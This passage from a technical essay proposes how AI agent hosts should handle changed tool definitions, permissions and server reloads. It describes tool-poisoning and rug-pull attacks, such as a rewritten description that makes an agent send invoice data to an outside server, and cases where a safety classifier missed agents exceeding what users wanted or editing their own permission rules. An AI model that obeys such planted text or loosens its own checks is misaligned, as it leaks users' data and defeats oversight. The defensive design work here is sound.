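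Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in them. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their own files. The decline during a session fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the firm randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

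Even so, the numbers show how inattention could limit the benefit of asking more often. Suppose a model makes 100 unwanted destructive calls, spread evenly over the pairs in Yao and colleagues' study. Under current defaults, roughly 35 would trigger a prompt, and a person who stopped 13.6% of those would stop about five. If every host asked unless a tool was marked safe, roughly 94 would trigger a prompt, and the person would stop about 13. But if the extra prompts made people less attentive and the rate fell to the 5% seen late in sessions, the person would again stop only about five. This is only an illustration, since it combines two very different studies, but it shows that the benefit of a stricter default depends on keeping harmless prompts rare.

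Developers' own reports also suggest that many prompts get little attention. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same, which was not significantly lower than among the others. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). The sample was not representative, and approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be reasonable. But the results give little support to the idea that experienced or well-informed users will make up for poor prompts.

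Some people avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often such accidents happen.

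Hosts could also write more informative prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in current products show only a one-line command. If that command starts a script, the user can't see from the prompt what the script contains. The same would be true of a prompt for the web shop's unversioned `npx` command. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, including changes to production configurations. Diffs may help by giving people something specific to check, but careful people may also be more likely to read them.

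Hosts often remember a user's answer so that they can prompt less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A host should therefore not treat a series of quick approvals as evidence that the user wants it to approve the next request automatically.

### Replacing the person with a classifier

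Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used auto mode by default. In this mode, a language model classifier reviews actions that Claude Code's built-in rules don't already allow, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the test with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught only six of the commands it missed, and 110 got past both.

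*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that the classifier did less well on a harder test, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

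The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results that tools return. One of its default rules blocks the agent from changing its own permission settings, so it can catch some harmful configuration changes before a reload. But when the tracker's operator publishes a new tool definition, the agent has taken no action for the classifier to review. Going by Anthropic's description, the classifier would only have something to review once the model made a call under the new definition.

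### No evidence yet on reload prompts

No published study appears to have tested whether people notice a harmful change when a host asks them to approve a reload. Anthropic's testers judged commands instead, and Wu and colleagues asked about agents' actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions using four different displays.

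People might judge reload prompts better than command prompts, because reload prompts should be much rarer and can show the old and new text side by side. But a changed sentence in a tool description looks less alarming than a command that deletes files, and its effect may depend on other tools that the prompt doesn't show. People could also approve a reload prompt as quickly as the dozens of routine requests around it. Researchers could test this by hiding a harmful change among ordinary tool updates and varying the display and the number of earlier prompts.

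## Which reloads should need confirmation or review

The tracker's operator may rewrite a tool definition, or a colleague may commit a new `url`. If the host asks the user to confirm every such change, people will stop reading the questions, but if it applies them all without asking, whoever makes a change also decides that it takes effect.

### Four responses to a change

- Apply and log: the host starts using the new version and records the old text, the new text and the time.
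- Ask the user: the host holds the change back until the person using the agent says yes or no.
- Send to review: the host holds the change back until someone responsible for the configuration has examined it. The answer then applies to everyone who shares that configuration.
- Keep the old configuration: the host rejects the change and continues with the last approved version.

Asking the user to confirm works for a change that affects only them and that they can judge, such as a token with broader access to their own account. Review is better for a change that also affects colleagues, or that takes more time to understand than anyone has in the middle of a task. Microsoft's *MCP03*, a guide to tool poisoning, suggests having a model search tool descriptions for hidden instructions before anyone approves them. That model should have no tools of its own, because it reads the same hostile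 text as the agent.

The host should reject a change that is invalid or that its author had no right to make. With a remote server, the host can keep the old definition but not the old code, so it often has to block the changed tool as well. It doesn't have to reject everything else from that server. For servers reached over HTTP, the Model Context Protocol already requires the host to leave out a tool whose definition breaks the rules for copying arguments into HTTP headers, while the server's other tools keep working.

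### The argument for a new decision

1. An approval covers only what the approver could have known when giving it.
2. Some reloads give the agent new authority, send data to new recipients or put new text before the model, and the approver could not have known about these additions.
3. Additions of these kinds need somebody's approval.
4. Those reloads therefore need a new decision.

Hardly anyone disputes that such additions need approval, since that is why hosts ask about new servers at all.

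Microsoft (2026) describes an attack pattern in which one reload makes two of these additions. A finance team's agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. The person responsible for the service approved that server without a separate security review. An update then changes the tool's description, but not its name or the summary that users see. The new description tells the model to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to each call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent also sends the invoice summary to the server. The approver knew that the server would receive bank details but could not have known that it would receive invoice data.

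Microsoft does not identify an affected organization, so the case is best read as an illustration. But according to the NSA, a server that users already trust can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval, and users often don't learn of the change. The agency cites a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it after the second use.

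An approval can cover future changes of a kind the approver expected, from a publisher they chose. Automatic browser updates are an example. Users know nothing about each new version, but they knew when they chose the browser that it would keep changing and who would change it. This is consistent with the claim that an approval covers only what the approver could know, because the users knowingly approved a whole class of changes. Few people would want to approve each update, and security fixes arrive sooner because nobody has to.

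Phone operating systems limit such a class with permissions. An app can update itself overnight, but it still has to ask before it first uses the camera. The operating system enforces this limit, so the app's publisher can't remove it. Bhatt and colleagues compare their proposal for signed tool definitions to this permission model. By contrast, adding a sentence to a tool description doesn't trigger a permission check. Standing trust in a tool server is therefore reasonable only to the extent that something outside the publisher's control, such as a read-only database account or a sandbox, limits the damage.

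Another safeguard for browser updates is that millions of people receive much the same browser, so one researcher who finds a harmful release can warn everyone. Remote tool servers may lack this safeguard because they can return different tools to callers with different permissions. A harmful definition might then reach only one company.

Some hosts keep trusting a folder after its contents change, though the user never clearly agreed to that. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that coding agents ask about a folder only once, and Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that a project's servers can start without a separate prompt once the folder is trusted. A developer who trusts a folder cannot know what colleagues will later commit to it.

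A more serious objection is that users would see too many prompts. Almost every reworded description counts as "new text before the model". If each one led to a prompt, users would develop approval fatigue and again approve things they hadn't understood. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) warns that reflexive approval can significantly weaken human checks.

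This is a good reason not to prompt the user about most text changes, but someone still has to decide whether to accept them. A reviewer can decide once for the whole team, or an administrator can decide in advance by writing a rule, though somebody still has to read the new text.

### A response for each kind of change

The argument gives the host a test for applying a change without asking anyone:

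```text
apply and log only if   actions_new     ⊆  actions_old
                  and   recipients_new  ⊆  recipients_old
                  and   text_new        =  text_old
```

The sign `⊆` means that everything in the new set was already in the old one. The text has to be identical because deletions can matter too. If the operator removes the sentence "Never include customer addresses" from a description, the model loses a warning. The host can apply this test to rules, addresses and definitions, but not to a remote server's code.

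The table applies the test to each kind of change. Responses marked "Inference" follow from the argument, but no cited source prescribes them.

| Change | Response | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch command or package version | Review if colleagues share the entry; otherwise ask the user | It decides what code runs on the laptop | Specification for one-click installation; vendor practice in Cursor for later edits; inference for review |
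| Server address | Review if shared, otherwise ask the user; send no credential before the answer | Data and tokens go to a new recipient | Vendor practice in Cursor for asking again; inference for the rest |
| Wider token scope | Ask the user through the login page | The agent can do more in the user's name | Specification |
| New tool | Leave it off until someone enables it | It adds an action and new text | Guidance from Microsoft; vendor practice in ChatGPT workspaces |
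| Description | Review | The model may follow the new text | Guidance from Microsoft for critical agents; inference for others |
| Input schema | Review if it adds or loosens an argument; apply and log if it only tightens one | A new argument can carry new data | Research proposal by Bhatt and colleagues for asking again; inference for the exception |
| Annotation | Apply and log if it calls for more caution; otherwise keep the old one, or review it if the server is trusted | It may switch off a later confirmation | Specification for distrusting annotations; inference for the rest |
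| Permission rule | Apply and log if it only restricts; otherwise review; keep the old rule if the agent made the edit | A looser rule removes a later check | Vendor practice in Claude Code's auto mode for the agent's own edits; inference for the rest |
| Removal | Apply and log if the agent only loses abilities; review if a restriction disappears | Removing a limit adds authority | Inference |

Microsoft advises treating tool descriptions like system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. Few companies would let an outside supplier rewrite their system prompts without telling anyone. The advice to require review covers only critical agents, which is sensible if a company has hundreds of agents. But an agent that can read private data and send text outside the company is critical in practice, even if its owner considers it minor.

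A developer who works alone is also the reviewer, but the distinction between confirmation and review is still useful. The developer can compare the old and new text of waiting changes side by side once a week, instead of answering a prompt in the middle of a task.

Nothing in the table would catch a change in what a token's existing scope permits. For example, the tracker's operator could let `tickets:comment` also permit deletion without renaming the scope. The token would stay the same, so the host would have no sign of the change. The Model Context Protocol guidance lists such silent changes in meaning among common mistakes. Only the operator can avoid them, by giving the new permission a new scope.

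### When a removal adds authority

Deleting a line from a configuration looks like the safest kind of change. But suppose the tracker offers nine tools, and the team's rules allow all of them except `delete_ticket`:

```text
permitted = allowed − denied

before:  9 − 1 = 8 tools
after:   9 − 0 = 9 tools
```

If a colleague deletes the deny rule, the agent can now delete tickets. Removing a rule that requires confirmation or a setting that turns on the sandbox also loosens the limits on the agent. The host should therefore compare what the agent can do before and after the change, regardless of whether the edit added or removed text.

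Removing an entry can expand access in ways that are easy to miss. If a developer deletes a private `orders-db` entry that uses a read-only account, the shared entry it was overriding takes effect, and that entry's account may have write access.

Removing a line from an input schema can also expand what it accepts. In the schema format that MCP uses, `"additionalProperties": false` makes a tool reject any argument the schema doesn't list. Without that line, the schema accepts extra arguments of any name, and whoever writes the tool's description could ask the model to fill one in.

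Removing a tool usually reduces what the agent can do, but a model that has lost a narrow tool may try to reach the same goal with a broader one. For example, if the team removes a tool that looks up one order by its number, the assistant will probably use `run_query`, which can read the whole table. The host can apply the removal immediately but should tell the user.

### What a good prompt shows

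A person can judge a change only if the prompt shows the difference, its source and the new authority. For a new argument in the tracker's tool for creating tickets, it might look like this:

```text
Changed tool:  create_ticket
Source:        new tool list from tracker.example.com, fetched at 10:20

  arguments before:  title, body
  arguments now:     title, body, context
  + context: "Contents of files related to the problem (optional)"

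New authority: the agent can send any text to the tracker in "context".
This agent can read: project files, orders-db

[ Keep the old version ]   [ Send to review ]   [ Accept ]
```

The host should write the lines about authority from its own records. If it copied them from the server's release notes, or had the model write them after reading the new description, an attacker could influence the explanation. The host can't determine what the operator will do with the files, and the prompt shouldn't suggest that it can.

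When a reload changes a command, the difference shown to the user has to include every argument, as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) already requires for one-click installation. MCP's guidance also advises highlighting risky parts, such as a request for administrator rights. Visual Studio Code's installation dialog shows exactly what will run, according to the blog den.dev. Long commands should wrap, because users can easily miss a harmful argument if they have to scroll sideways.

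Whether to approve an edit can depend on its source. A developer who changed `command` a minute ago will recognize the edit. If the agent changed it after reading a customer's ticket, the first line of the confirmation prompt should include that fact. For a shared file, the source is the commit and its author, and for a package it is the publisher and version.

If the user closes the dialog without choosing, the host should keep the old version. Accepting should approve only the version on screen, which pinning makes possible.

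### When to reload

A host that has fetched a new tool list can still wait for a good moment to apply it. The best moment is between tasks, once the model has given its answer and no call is running. The host can then proceed in this order:

1. Stop starting calls to the affected server and let running ones finish. Cutting off a call and sending it again can create a duplicate ticket, and noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* points out that long calls have to repeat their work.
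2. Settle any call that is waiting for the user. If the tracker has asked whether to delete ticket 88, a reload before the host returns the answer would send that answer to a tool the user hasn't seen. The host should get the answer first, or drop the question and let the model start again.
3. Apply related changes together, with restrictions first. If a commit adds a server and a rule against one of its tools, loading the server before the rule would leave that tool open for a moment.
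4. Reconsider old approvals and tokens. The host should cancel any "always allow" answer for a changed tool. After a change of address or a cut in scopes, it should get a new token, and the old one should be revoked so that it doesn't stay valid until it expires.
5. Tell the model what has changed, or start a new context. The conversation may still contain results from the old tools, including identifiers such as the number of a shopping basket. The new version may not recognize them, and the Model Context Protocol advises servers to return an error that says so.

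Changes that only take authority away should take effect immediately. If an administrator blocks a server because someone has found malicious code in it, the block should not wait for the task to end, even if a call fails as a result. The team may then have to check for a duplicate ticket, but this is much better than leaving a malicious server running.

An agent that works for days may rarely be between tasks, so the team has to set a maximum wait. When the time is up, the host can pause the agent after its current call and reload the configuration.

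### A corrected typo

If the operator corrects "Serach tickets by keyword" to "Search tickets by keyword", the fingerprint no longer matches, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the change is harmless. The size of the edit isn't a reliable guide either, because changing "not" to "now" in "Comments are not public" replaces only one letter but reverses the meaning.

The host should put the correction in the review queue without interrupting the developer, and the assistant can keep searching with the misspelled description in the meantime. Blocking a changed tool is the safer default, but here the schema is the same and the token permits only reading, which limits the possible harm. For `add_comment`, the host should block calls until someone has reviewed the change.

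trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* gives similar advice for companies that monitor tool definitions. Most alarms come from ordinary updates in which a maintainer has reworded a few descriptions. If the server's version number has changed too, the article recommends sending the change to a queue for renewed approval instead of raising a security alarm. The queue is a good place for it, as long as nobody takes the new version number as a sign of safety. The harmful release of `postmark-mcp` had a new version number as well.

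### A new field for file contents

The operator adds the optional `context` argument shown in the prompt above. The token's scope is the same, and the tracker is still the only recipient, but the model can now send it whole files from the project. Until now, the tracker received only what someone would write in a ticket. Developers would normally call this a compatible change because old calls still work.

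This resembles Microsoft's invoice case, where an extra argument also carried the data out. The Coalition for Secure AI lists hidden arguments and harmful default values among the ways to poison a schema. The operator may equally well be honest and want better bug reports. Either way, one developer shouldn't decide for the whole company whether its source code goes into the tracker, so the change should go to review.

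The team loses little by waiting, because the argument is optional. The host can keep showing the model the old schema and should reject any call that contains `context`, in case the model guesses the name. If the reviewer accepts the change, the host could still prompt the developer for confirmation whenever the model fills that argument.

A smaller schema edit can expose data to more recipients without adding an argument. If an operator marks an existing argument with `x-mcp-header`, the host also copies its value into an HTTP header, which load balancers and proxies may read. Under the Model Context Protocol, server developers should not mark passwords or personal data this way, but a reviewer should still check for such markings, since the tool's description may not mention them.

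### A server at a new domain

A colleague changes the tracker's `url` from `tracker.example.com` to `tracker.example.net` and commits it with the message "new address". The change may be harmless, but a host that applied it without confirmation would send the token to the new address. Because the entry is still called `tracker`, every permission rule for that name would also apply to the new server, whoever runs it.

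The host should not connect to the new address or send it the token. A reviewer should confirm the move with the tracker's company through a contact the team already had, because a link in the commit could lead to the attacker. If the move is genuine, the team creates a new token for the new address and revokes the old one. If the host logs in through OAuth, the developer has to log in again, because the old token's audience is the old address. The host also drops its stored approvals and treats the tools as new.

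The old server could also redirect requests to the new domain without any change to the file. The host should treat a redirect to another domain as a change of address and send no token until someone approves the change.

### A security patch at night

Suppose the team has pinned `@example/db-server` to version 2.3.1, and an agent uses it at 03:00 every night to summarize failed orders. At 02:00, when nobody is awake to approve an update, the publisher releases version 2.3.2, which fixes a serious flaw.

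Keeping the old version leaves the host running code with a known flaw, but installing the new one means running a release that nobody on the team has seen. An attacker with a stolen publishing token could also label a malicious release an urgent patch. A rule to wait a day before installing any new release would have avoided the malicious version of Cline, which was available for only about eight hours, but it would also delay the fix for a real flaw by a day.

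The host can also turn the server off until morning. Neither version then runs, and the team gets its summary a few hours late. This is clearly the best default for the web shop, but it would be a poor one for an agent that has to stop fraudulent payments overnight.

A team that can't afford the interruption can make the decision in advance. Its rule might let the host install a patch at night if all of these conditions hold:

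- An independent database of flaws, and not only the publisher's own notes, lists the flaw and names the new version as the fix.
- The release has a valid signature from the project's usual release process.
- The tool definitions have the same fingerprints as before.
- The launch command differs only in the version number, and the server keeps its database account and sandbox.

If any condition fails, the host turns the server off. If they all hold, it installs the patch, logs the change and puts it at the top of the morning's review queue. The team trusts the publisher in advance, as people do with automatic browser updates, but within limits the team has chosen. This can still go wrong if an attacker controls the whole release process, in which case the sandbox and the read-only account have to contain the damage.

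The rule works only if the team knows which versions it runs. The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of all MCP tools, with their versions and patch history, so that an organization can respond quickly when a flaw is disclosed. This problem rarely arises with a remote server, because the operator installs the patch and the team usually sees no difference.

### How many prompts each rule would cause

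Under a strict rule, the host asks the developer about every change. Under a selective rule, it follows the table of responses. The weekly numbers below are illustrative and do not come from measurements. They assume a developer with ten servers that change often, and one reviewer for the team:

| Kind of change | Changes a week | Prompts, strict rule | Prompts, selective rule | Reviews, selective rule |
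|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| New package version | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Changed input schema | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| New tool | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Edit to the shared project file | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Changed annotation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Removed tool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wider token scope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit to the developer's own settings | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 2 | 15 |

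If eight developers share these servers, the strict rule causes 160 prompts a week across the team. The selective rule causes 16 prompts and 15 reviews, because each review covers the whole team.

The selective rule can take longer than the strict one. If a prompt takes ten seconds and a review takes five minutes, the team spends about 27 minutes a week under the strict rule and 78 under the selective one. The strict rule is faster only because ten seconds is too short to examine a changed schema. If all eight developers spent five minutes on each prompt, they would need more than 13 hours a week.

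The result depends heavily on how often tools change. If they changed as rarely as the registry entries in Bharti's study, each developer would see about one prompt a month, and the strict rule would be simple and bearable. Tool definitions probably change more often, but nobody seems to have measured the rate for the servers a typical team uses. A team can measure it by having its host log every change for a month before choosing a rule.
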